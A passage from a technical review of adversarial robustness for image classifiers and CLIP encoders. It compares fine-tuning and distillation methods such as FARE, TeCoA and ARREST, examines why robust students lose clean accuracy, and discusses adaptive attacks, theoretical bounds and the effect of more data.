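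In Jiang and colleagues' table, the average clean accuracy for PMG-AFT trained at 1/255 is too low because the clean PCAM entry repeats the robust accuracy of 12.87%. If the true value is near the 49.80% of the version trained at 4/255, the average rises from 39.93% to about 42.2%.

### Targeted attacks that another model can recognise

*Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (Yang and Zhou, October 2026) studied a different property from robust accuracy. An attacker changes a picture so that an encoder scores it as similar to a chosen text, such as the name of another object. The paper tested whether a separate classifier, a ResNet-50, would also label the altered picture as that object. This test shows what an attack has to do to change a robust encoder's output.

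The study compared the original CLIP with encoders fine-tuned by FARE, TeCoA, PMG-AFT and a TRADES-style loss, and with SigLIP, a separate model trained without attacks. At 4/255, the ResNet-50 saw almost nothing of the target in any encoder's attacked pictures. At 64/255, a quarter of the pixel range, it ranked the target among its top five classes in these shares of pictures:

| Attacked encoder | Target in the ResNet-50's top five |
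|---|---|
| SigLIP | 1.3% |
| Original CLIP | 2.0% |
| FARE | 18.0% |
| TRADES-style | 21.3% |
| PMG-AFT | 26.3% |
| TeCoA | 26.7% |

Attacks on the fine-tuned encoders thus tend to add features that the ResNet-50 can also detect, while the original CLIP responds to changes that have little effect on the ResNet-50. But the average evidence for the target never reached the level that Yang and Zhou got by blending the picture half and half with a real picture of the target.

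The result is also a reason not to compare defences by an encoder's own similarity score. At 64/255, a 100-step PGD attack raised the original CLIP's similarity to the target text to 0.63, compared with 0.49 for the standard 20-step attack, but the ResNet-50 detected slightly less of the target. The ranking of the fine-tuned encoders is less certain because the PMG-AFT encoder's training only partly followed the published recipe and the FARE encoder's training budget is unclear.

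### What an adaptive attack should include

An attacker who knows that a student learned from a frozen clean model can do more than run AutoAttack, particularly with CLIP, whose original weights are public. A thorough test would include the following:

1. Attack the student alone, using the teacher's gradients at most to suggest starting points.
2. Maximise the quantity that training held down, such as the distance from the teacher's clean logits or embedding, then switch to the correct class's lead over a rival. The largest shift in an embedding does not necessarily change the label.
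3. Aim at each plausible wrong class separately. For CLIP, also vary the sentences that describe the classes.
4. Search over step sizes and numbers of steps, and restart from many random points.
5. Add perturbations computed on the teacher and on other robust models, as well as attacks that use no gradients.
6. Count an image as broken if any attempt succeeds, and check that accuracy falls to about zero as the budget grows.

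Cui and colleagues tested AGFT in 15 attack settings, none designed specifically for it. Its accuracy averages 52.34% across them, but an attacker would choose the most harmful one, AutoAttack, which reduces accuracy to 42.81%. Random-target attacks raise the average because they must cause a particular error, which is harder than causing any error.

Few of the other tests used attacks designed for the specific defence. LBGAT was tested with AutoAttack, the C&W loss and perturbations transferred from other models, and Suzuki and colleagues relied on AutoAttack for ARREST. TgRA's first results don't include AutoAttack. Fu and colleagues tried what they called an adaptive attack on HPT-GPD, but it was weaker than plain PGD. Yang and Zhou planned an attack with an adaptive objective but dropped it under a rule they had set in advance. Schlarmann and colleagues came closest to a tailored attack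 with FARE, because their staged attack on LLaVA targeted the captions and answers of the whole system. Among the language-model methods, BCT and OPCT were tested with an attacker trained against each defended model.

Certified accuracy is proven to hold against every attack within the perturbation limit. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports it for students trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With a clean teacher, the student reached 53.31% clean accuracy, 36.34% under AutoAttack and 35.37% certified. A stronger attack could therefore lower the AutoAttack result by at most about one point, but clean accuracy is about 35 points below that of the students above. A robust teacher gave better results on all three measures.

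### Results side by side

The rows in the final table can't be ranked against each other because an 8/255 attack on a ten-class problem and a 1/255 attack averaged over many datasets are different tests. Accuracy in the PGD rows would also be lower under AutoAttack. The share recovered is measured against plain adversarial training for the classifiers and TeCoA for CLIP, unless the cell names another baseline. PMG-AFT's two rows show how much results for one method can vary between studies. "Auto-PGD" means the two versions of that attack in AutoAttack, without AutoAttack's other two attacks.

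| Method | Model | Budget | Attack | Clean | Robust | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10 classifiers** | | | | | | |
| BGAT | WideResNet-34-10 | 8/255 | PGD | 89.00% | 55.40% | 24% |
| LBGAT, trained guide | WideResNet-34-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 88.22% | 52.86% | 16% |
| LTD | WideResNet-34-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 86.20% | 55.09% | about 10% (TRADES) |
| Logit matching, λ = 0.2 | ResNet-18 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 86.33% | 50.56% | 13% |
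| ARREST, original | WideResNet-34-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 90.24% | 50.20% | 38% |
| ARREST, retrained | WideResNet-34-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 88.42% | 49.45% | 23% |
| AFD | WideResNet-34-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 88.08% | 51.62% | 19% |
| TgRA, β = 6 | WideResNet-34-10 | 8/255 | PGD | 88.22% | 46.39% | – |
| **CLIP, zero-shot averages** | | | | | | |
| FARE, original | ViT-L/14 | 4/255 | Auto-PGD | 61.1% | 32.4% | 37% |
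| FARE, retrained | ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | AutoAttack | 59.45% | 20.97% | 76% |
| LORE | ViT-B/32 | 4/255 | Auto-PGD | 50.2% | 22.5% | 28% (FARE) |
| PMG-AFT, original | ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | AutoAttack | 55.71% | 17.91% | 67% |
| PMG-AFT, retrained | ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | AutoAttack | 59.23% | 40.09% | 25% |
| AGFT | ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | AutoAttack | 61.35% | 42.81% | 48% |
| HPT-GPD | ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | Auto-PGD | 57.75% | 11.43% | 83% |
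| AdvFLYP, both penalties | ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | AutoAttack | 55.84% | 37.74% | 42% |

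## Why part of the clean accuracy stays lost

On clean CIFAR-10 images, ARREST's student remains about five points less accurate than its teacher. FARE's students are also less accurate than the original CLIP on clean images. Perhaps no network could match the teacher across all the perturbations an attacker is allowed, or such a network exists but training doesn't find it. Part of the loss may also come from the choice of fine-tuning images, or from changing layers that would be better left alone.

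### Targets that no student can meet

Suppose two images x₁ and x₂ differ by at most 2ε in every pixel value. Their midpoint z is then within the budget of both, so an attacker can turn either image into z. The student has only one response to z, but the objective sets two targets for it, the teacher's responses t₁ and t₂ to the two clean images. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|t_1 - t_2\| \le \|t_1 - h_\theta(z)\| + \|h_\theta(z) - t_2\|.$$

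At least one term on the right must be ‖t₁ − t₂‖/2 or more, so the student's output is at least that far from one of the targets. With a squared distance such as FARE's, the two images' worst-case losses average at least ‖t₁ − t₂‖²/4, however large the network is.

For example, suppose the teacher's logits for cat, dog and truck are (3, 5, −2) on a dog picture and (5, 3, −2) on a cat picture. These targets are 2.83 apart, so the student's output at z must be at least 1.41 away from one of them. The output that minimizes the larger error is (4, 4, −2), which scores cat and dog equally.

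The bound applies at z, so the student could still classify both clean images correctly. But training on attacked images does little to make it match the teacher more closely at the clean image than at the worst point in the box. Clean accuracy can therefore fall too, as in Zhang and colleagues' toy example of narrow strips with alternating classes.

### How far apart real images are

This problem seems to be rare in the usual datasets. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. Distance here means the largest difference in any one pixel value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The boxes around two images can overlap only if the images are at most 2ε apart.

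| Dataset | 2ε | Smallest distance, training images | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the figures leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures.

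Yang and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart and the perturbation budget is at most r. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest image. An attacked image is at most r from its own class and at least 2r − r = r from every other, so no perturbation smaller than r can change the predicted class. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

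The theorem concerns labels, whereas a distilled student also has to match different targets for images of the same class. A function can do this too if no two boxes overlap, by returning the teacher's response to x everywhere in the box around x. Yang and colleagues didn't measure distances within classes, so some near-duplicates may have overlapping boxes. Failing to match both targets in the overlap should reduce accuracy only slightly, since both usually favour the same class.

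The function doesn't have to be especially steep either. The closest CIFAR-10 pair is 0.212 apart, and the boxes around the two images leave a gap of 0.150. Across that gap, the function has to change about 1.4 times as fast as it would if it changed at a constant rate from one image to the other.

However, a box may contain pictures that people would assign to another class, even if the dataset has no such picture. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had altered to fool a very robust network. From this small study, they estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked images, so some targets may be unreasonable even where they are mathematically possible.

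These results suggest that the main difficulty is learning. Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training and TRADES both leave large gaps between training and test accuracy, on both clean and attacked images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed the gaps for TRADES and improved its test accuracy on both types of image.

### Features that small perturbations can flip

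A non-robust feature, such as a faint texture that usually accompanies one class, helps to classify clean images, but a permitted perturbation can reverse it. The clean teacher can use such features, while a student trained on attacked images has to find others, which may be much harder to learn.

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) built an extreme case. Each example is a list of d numbers. All but the last are +1 or −1 at random, and a fixed rule assigns each combination of them a label of +1 or −1. The last number is the label multiplied by a tiny δ.

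An ordinary classifier can read the label from the sign of the last number and always be right, but an attacker can erase this number with a change of δ. The other numbers also determine the label and are too large for the attacker to flip, so a perfectly robust classifier exists. However, the rule that links those numbers to the label follows no pattern, so a student can learn it only for the combinations it has seen.

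With 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 of these robust numbers, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of those combinations. The student can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy averages at most 50.6%.

Clean accuracy can also collapse. With a budget of 2δ, the attacker can make the last number indicate the wrong label, so adversarial training teaches the student to ignore it. The student then also guesses on new clean examples, while the teacher is always right. Distillation on the same 50,000 examples wouldn't help, because the teacher's outputs just match the labels. The teacher would help by labelling new examples, much as a standard-trained model supplies targets for extra images in the TRADES hybrid described earlier.

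Real images are less extreme, but Prach and Lampert found a similar pattern in them. They projected CIFAR-10 images onto directions that contain only a tiny share of the variation between images. Ordinary classifiers still did well on what remained, although small perturbations could overwrite it. Their robust networks, which limit how fast the output can change, fit the training images robustly but did much worse on new ones. More training data reliably improved robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

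They also prove that a finite amount of data always suffices if a robust classifier exists, but for CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, the formula for that amount gives a number with about 3,700 digits. Real images have far more structure than this worst-case guarantee assumes.

Network size matters too. Lee and Chung trained each of several architectures 60 times, using plain adversarial training, TRADES and distillation from four robust teachers. Of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, all 60 runs got 8,979 wrong with the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 with ResNet-18 and 1,559 with WideResNet-34-10. These counts are from the epoch with the best robust test accuracy. Longer training fits more images but generalises worse, so the result is compatible with Prach and Lampert's finding that robust networks can fit their training data.

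Lee and Chung also prove, for a simplified two-layer network, that a teacher harms the student by being confident about images the student can't learn robustly. The student can match that confidence only by memorising noise, which makes it less robust on new images. A teacher that is uncertain about those images avoids the problem. They studied robust teachers, but the argument plausibly applies to clean ones, which are confident about nearly all their training images and rely partly on features that the student can't use. The argument would also help explain why softened targets worked well in LTD and AGFT.

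### Clean and robust teachers

If non-robust features are the problem, a robust teacher should be easier to copy than a clean one. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (February 2026) tested this for certified training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, using each teacher's inner-layer features on clean images.

| Teacher | Student's clean accuracy | Student's certified accuracy |
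|---|---|---|
| None (CC-IBP) | 79.83% | 63.51% |
| Standard-trained | 81.48% | 62.52% |
| Adversarially trained | 81.55% | 64.60% |

The first row averages six runs, and the other two rows are single runs. Compared with no teacher, the clean teacher raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered certified accuracy by 1.0. The robust teacher raised certified accuracy, and it also raised clean accuracy by the same 1.7 points, even though adversarial training normally makes a teacher less accurate. The student evidently didn't benefit from any extra accuracy the clean teacher had.

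The robust teacher probably helped because its features change less under small perturbations, which makes them easier to reproduce across the whole box. Its advantage didn't come from being certifiable, since the verifier could certify only 1.2% of a sample of 500 test images for that teacher, compared with 64.4% for the student. A more accurate teacher also doesn't always produce a more accurate student. On Tiny ImageNet, a ResNet-18 teacher was 3.7 points more accurate than the usual one, but its student was 1.1 points less accurate on clean images. That teacher had trained for fewer epochs, which may have contributed.

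The study gives no AutoAttack result for the student with the clean teacher, so only other experiments can indicate whether the harm extends to ordinary robust accuracy, and their results are mixed. Zi and colleagues found that a clean teacher made the student less robust than having no teacher, while a robust teacher made it more robust. But clean teachers improved robustness in Al-Najjar and colleagues' experiments and in ARREST.

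Robust teachers thus tend to produce more robust students in both settings, but a clean teacher can still be better than none when robustness is tested with attacks. A clean teacher is probably a bigger problem for certification, because certified training computes the range of values each layer could take anywhere in the box, and features that react to small changes widen those ranges even if no attack exploits them.

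### FARE's losses on different datasets

FARE matches the original embeddings only on its fine-tuning images, which come from ImageNet. On other kinds of image, nothing directly stops the embeddings from changing. The percentages below are the clean accuracies that Schlarmann and colleagues report on each dataset for ViT-L/14, with the training budget in the column headings.

| Dataset | Original CLIP | TeCoA, 2/255 | FARE, 2/255 | FARE, 4/255 |
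|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9 | 80.2 | 74.2 | 70.4 |
| Caltech (varied objects) | 83.3 | 80.7 | 84.8 | 84.7 |
| ImageNet-S (sketches) | 59.6 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 56.7 |
| STL-10 (objects and animals) | 99.3 | 96.1 | 98.5 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.1 | 60.7 | 69.1 | 56.5 |
| PCAM (medical images) | 52.0 | 49.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Oxford Pets | 93.2 | 80.0 | 91.1 | 87.1 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 87.9 | 80.1 | 85.5 | 80.2 |
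| FGVC (aircraft types) | 31.8 | 14.0 | 26.7 | 22.0 |
| DTD (textures) | 55.2 | 44.4 | 50.0 | 43.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 87.5 | 89.5 | 77.7 |
| Cars | 77.9 | 50.1 | 70.5 | 63.8 |
| Flowers | 79.2 | 51.8 | 70.6 | 58.1 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6 | 26.1 | 25.4 | 18.3 |

At 2/255, EuroSAT accounts for nearly half of the total clean accuracy FARE loses on the 13 datasets outside ImageNet. Without EuroSAT, the average drop is 3.3 points, and FARE recovers 70% of the accuracy TeCoA loses, up from about half. FARE's accuracy doesn't fall on ImageNet-S, which contains sketches that look very different from photographs. ImageNet-S has the same classes as ImageNet, so familiar objects may matter more than a familiar style.

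FARE does about as badly as TeCoA on EuroSAT, so matching embeddings on ImageNet didn't help there. That would be expected if the frozen targets preserve accuracy only on the kinds of image used in fine-tuning. The same explanation fits FARE's larger drop in clean accuracy after fine-tuning on COCO, which covers fewer kinds of object than ImageNet.

Classifying satellite images could also depend unusually heavily on non-robust features. If so, better coverage wouldn't help much. Fine-tuning FARE on satellite images would distinguish these explanations and wouldn't require labels. Coverage can't explain the whole loss, because at 4/255 FARE loses 4.5 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet itself. It loses 17.5 points on CIFAR-10, whose classes are also everyday objects and animals.

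### Changes to deep layers

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, looked for the layers responsible for the loss of clean accuracy. They replaced the original CLIP's parts with FARE's one by one, beginning at the input. On Flowers102, clean accuracy fell gradually as the replacement reached deeper layers, and robustness also fell.

On Caltech256, another dataset of everyday objects, most of the robustness came from the first few parts of FARE. Its first layer alone, which turns patches of pixels into vectors, raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 0% to 55.0%. Adding the first attention module raised it to 80.7%, and later layers added little.

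These early parts of FARE discard information. The first layer suppresses fine detail, and the first attention module produces nearly the same output for every picture. The module's output for a plain white image had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with its outputs for 500 random images, compared with 0.37 in the original CLIP.

R-Adapt, the method Nie and colleagues published in March 2026, imitates both effects without changing any of CLIP's weights:

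1. Blur the input slightly with a Gaussian filter.
2. In the first block, replace the attention output h with αA + βh, where the "anchor" A is the same for every image.
3. Run the rest of the original encoder unchanged.

The anchor can be the original CLIP's response to a white image, which requires no training, or FARE's response to one. A third version, R-Adapt⁺, trains only the anchor, using 2,000 labeled, attacked ImageNet pictures. It sets α to 0.8 and β to 0.2. The averages below cover 16 datasets.

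| Encoder | Clean | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.8% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 49.6% | 48.2% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 52.8% |
| R-Adapt, anchor from original CLIP | 66.2% | 48.4% |
| R-Adapt, anchor from FARE | 64.5% | 55.6% |
| R-Adapt⁺ | 67.0% | 57.2% |

R-Adapt⁺ recovers 86% of the clean accuracy that TeCoA loses, compared with 33% for FARE. If R-Adapt⁺'s robustness is genuine, most of FARE's loss of clean accuracy is avoidable.

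The robust figures look too high, however. FARE scores 54.5% under PGD at 1/255 and 53.7% at 4/255, which is 2.5 points below its clean accuracy. When Schlarmann and colleagues tested FARE with the same training budget, an attack at 4/255 lowered its accuracy from 61.1% to 32.4%. The datasets differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Attacks that target a different model could produce this pattern. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked OpenFlamingo using the original CLIP as its encoder, then gave the resulting images to LLaVA with FARE as its encoder, the captions were no worse than on clean images. If Nie and colleagues' attacks also targeted the original CLIP, their results would be weak evidence of how well any of the defended encoders resists a direct attack. An attack that follows gradients through R-Adapt's filter and anchor would test this.

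The same doubt applies to the claim that robustness comes mostly from the early layers. The clean-accuracy results are more reliable. R-Adapt⁺ lost only 2.8 points from blurring the input and largely fixing one attention output, while FARE lost 13.6, so most of FARE's loss must come from its other weight changes. Those changes may still be needed to resist direct attacks.

The early parts seem to matter more for satellite images. On EuroSAT, blurring alone lowered clean accuracy from 54.8% to 52.0%, the anchor alone lowered it to 42.2%, and the two together lowered it to 46.2%. Part of FARE's drop on EuroSAT may therefore come from its nearly constant first attention module rather than from deep layers.

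### Larger networks and more data

If the main obstacle is learning, more data should reduce the loss of clean accuracy even without a teacher. The CIFAR-10 results on the RobustBench leaderboard support this. The table compares TRADES, LBGAT and ARREST with three leaderboard entries that use synthetic training images. The first two entries come from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), and the third is Bartoldson and colleagues' best model.

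| Training | Network | Synthetic images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| LBGAT | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 88.22% | 52.86% |
| ARREST | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 90.24% | 50.20% |
| *Better Diffusion Models* | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| *Better Diffusion Models* | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
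| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

A network slightly smaller than ARREST's, trained with 20 million synthetic images, is 2.2 points more accurate on clean images and 17 points more robust. A much larger network and more data add another 1.2 points of clean accuracy and 6.4 points of robust accuracy. The quality of the images also seems to matter, because an entry from 2021 used 100 million synthetic images with the same WideResNet-28-10 and reached only 87.50% clean and 63.38% robust accuracy.

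Bartoldson and colleagues' model still ranked first in April 2026. A modified version called MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under a stronger attack. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their model using TRADES without a frozen teacher, so high clean accuracy doesn't require one. Whether a frozen teacher would help at this scale is an open question.

More data has not eliminated the loss. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% on clean images, 5.85 points below the best undefended model. That comparison overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, since the undefended model has a different architecture. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches 96.0% without adversarial training, only 2.3 points above Bartoldson and colleagues' model. On CIFAR-100, the ten most robust models average 74.87%, which is 21.2 points below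 the best undefended model. When Bunzel compared ten CIFAR-100 models with undefended networks of the same architecture, the average gap was still 14 points.

Further scaling would take a great deal of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model already took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. They predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, which is about their estimate of human performance. Reaching that level with current methods would take around 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs.

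Another option is to keep using the clean model after training. MixedNUTS, also on RobustBench, combines the outputs of a standard-trained and a robust classifier, and reaches 95.19% on clean images and 69.71% under attack. The robust WideResNet-70-16 in the table, which has the same architecture as the robust half of MixedNUTS, scores 93.25% and 70.69%. Mixing in a clean model therefore seems to raise clean accuracy by about two points and lower robustness by about one, but it requires running two networks on every image.
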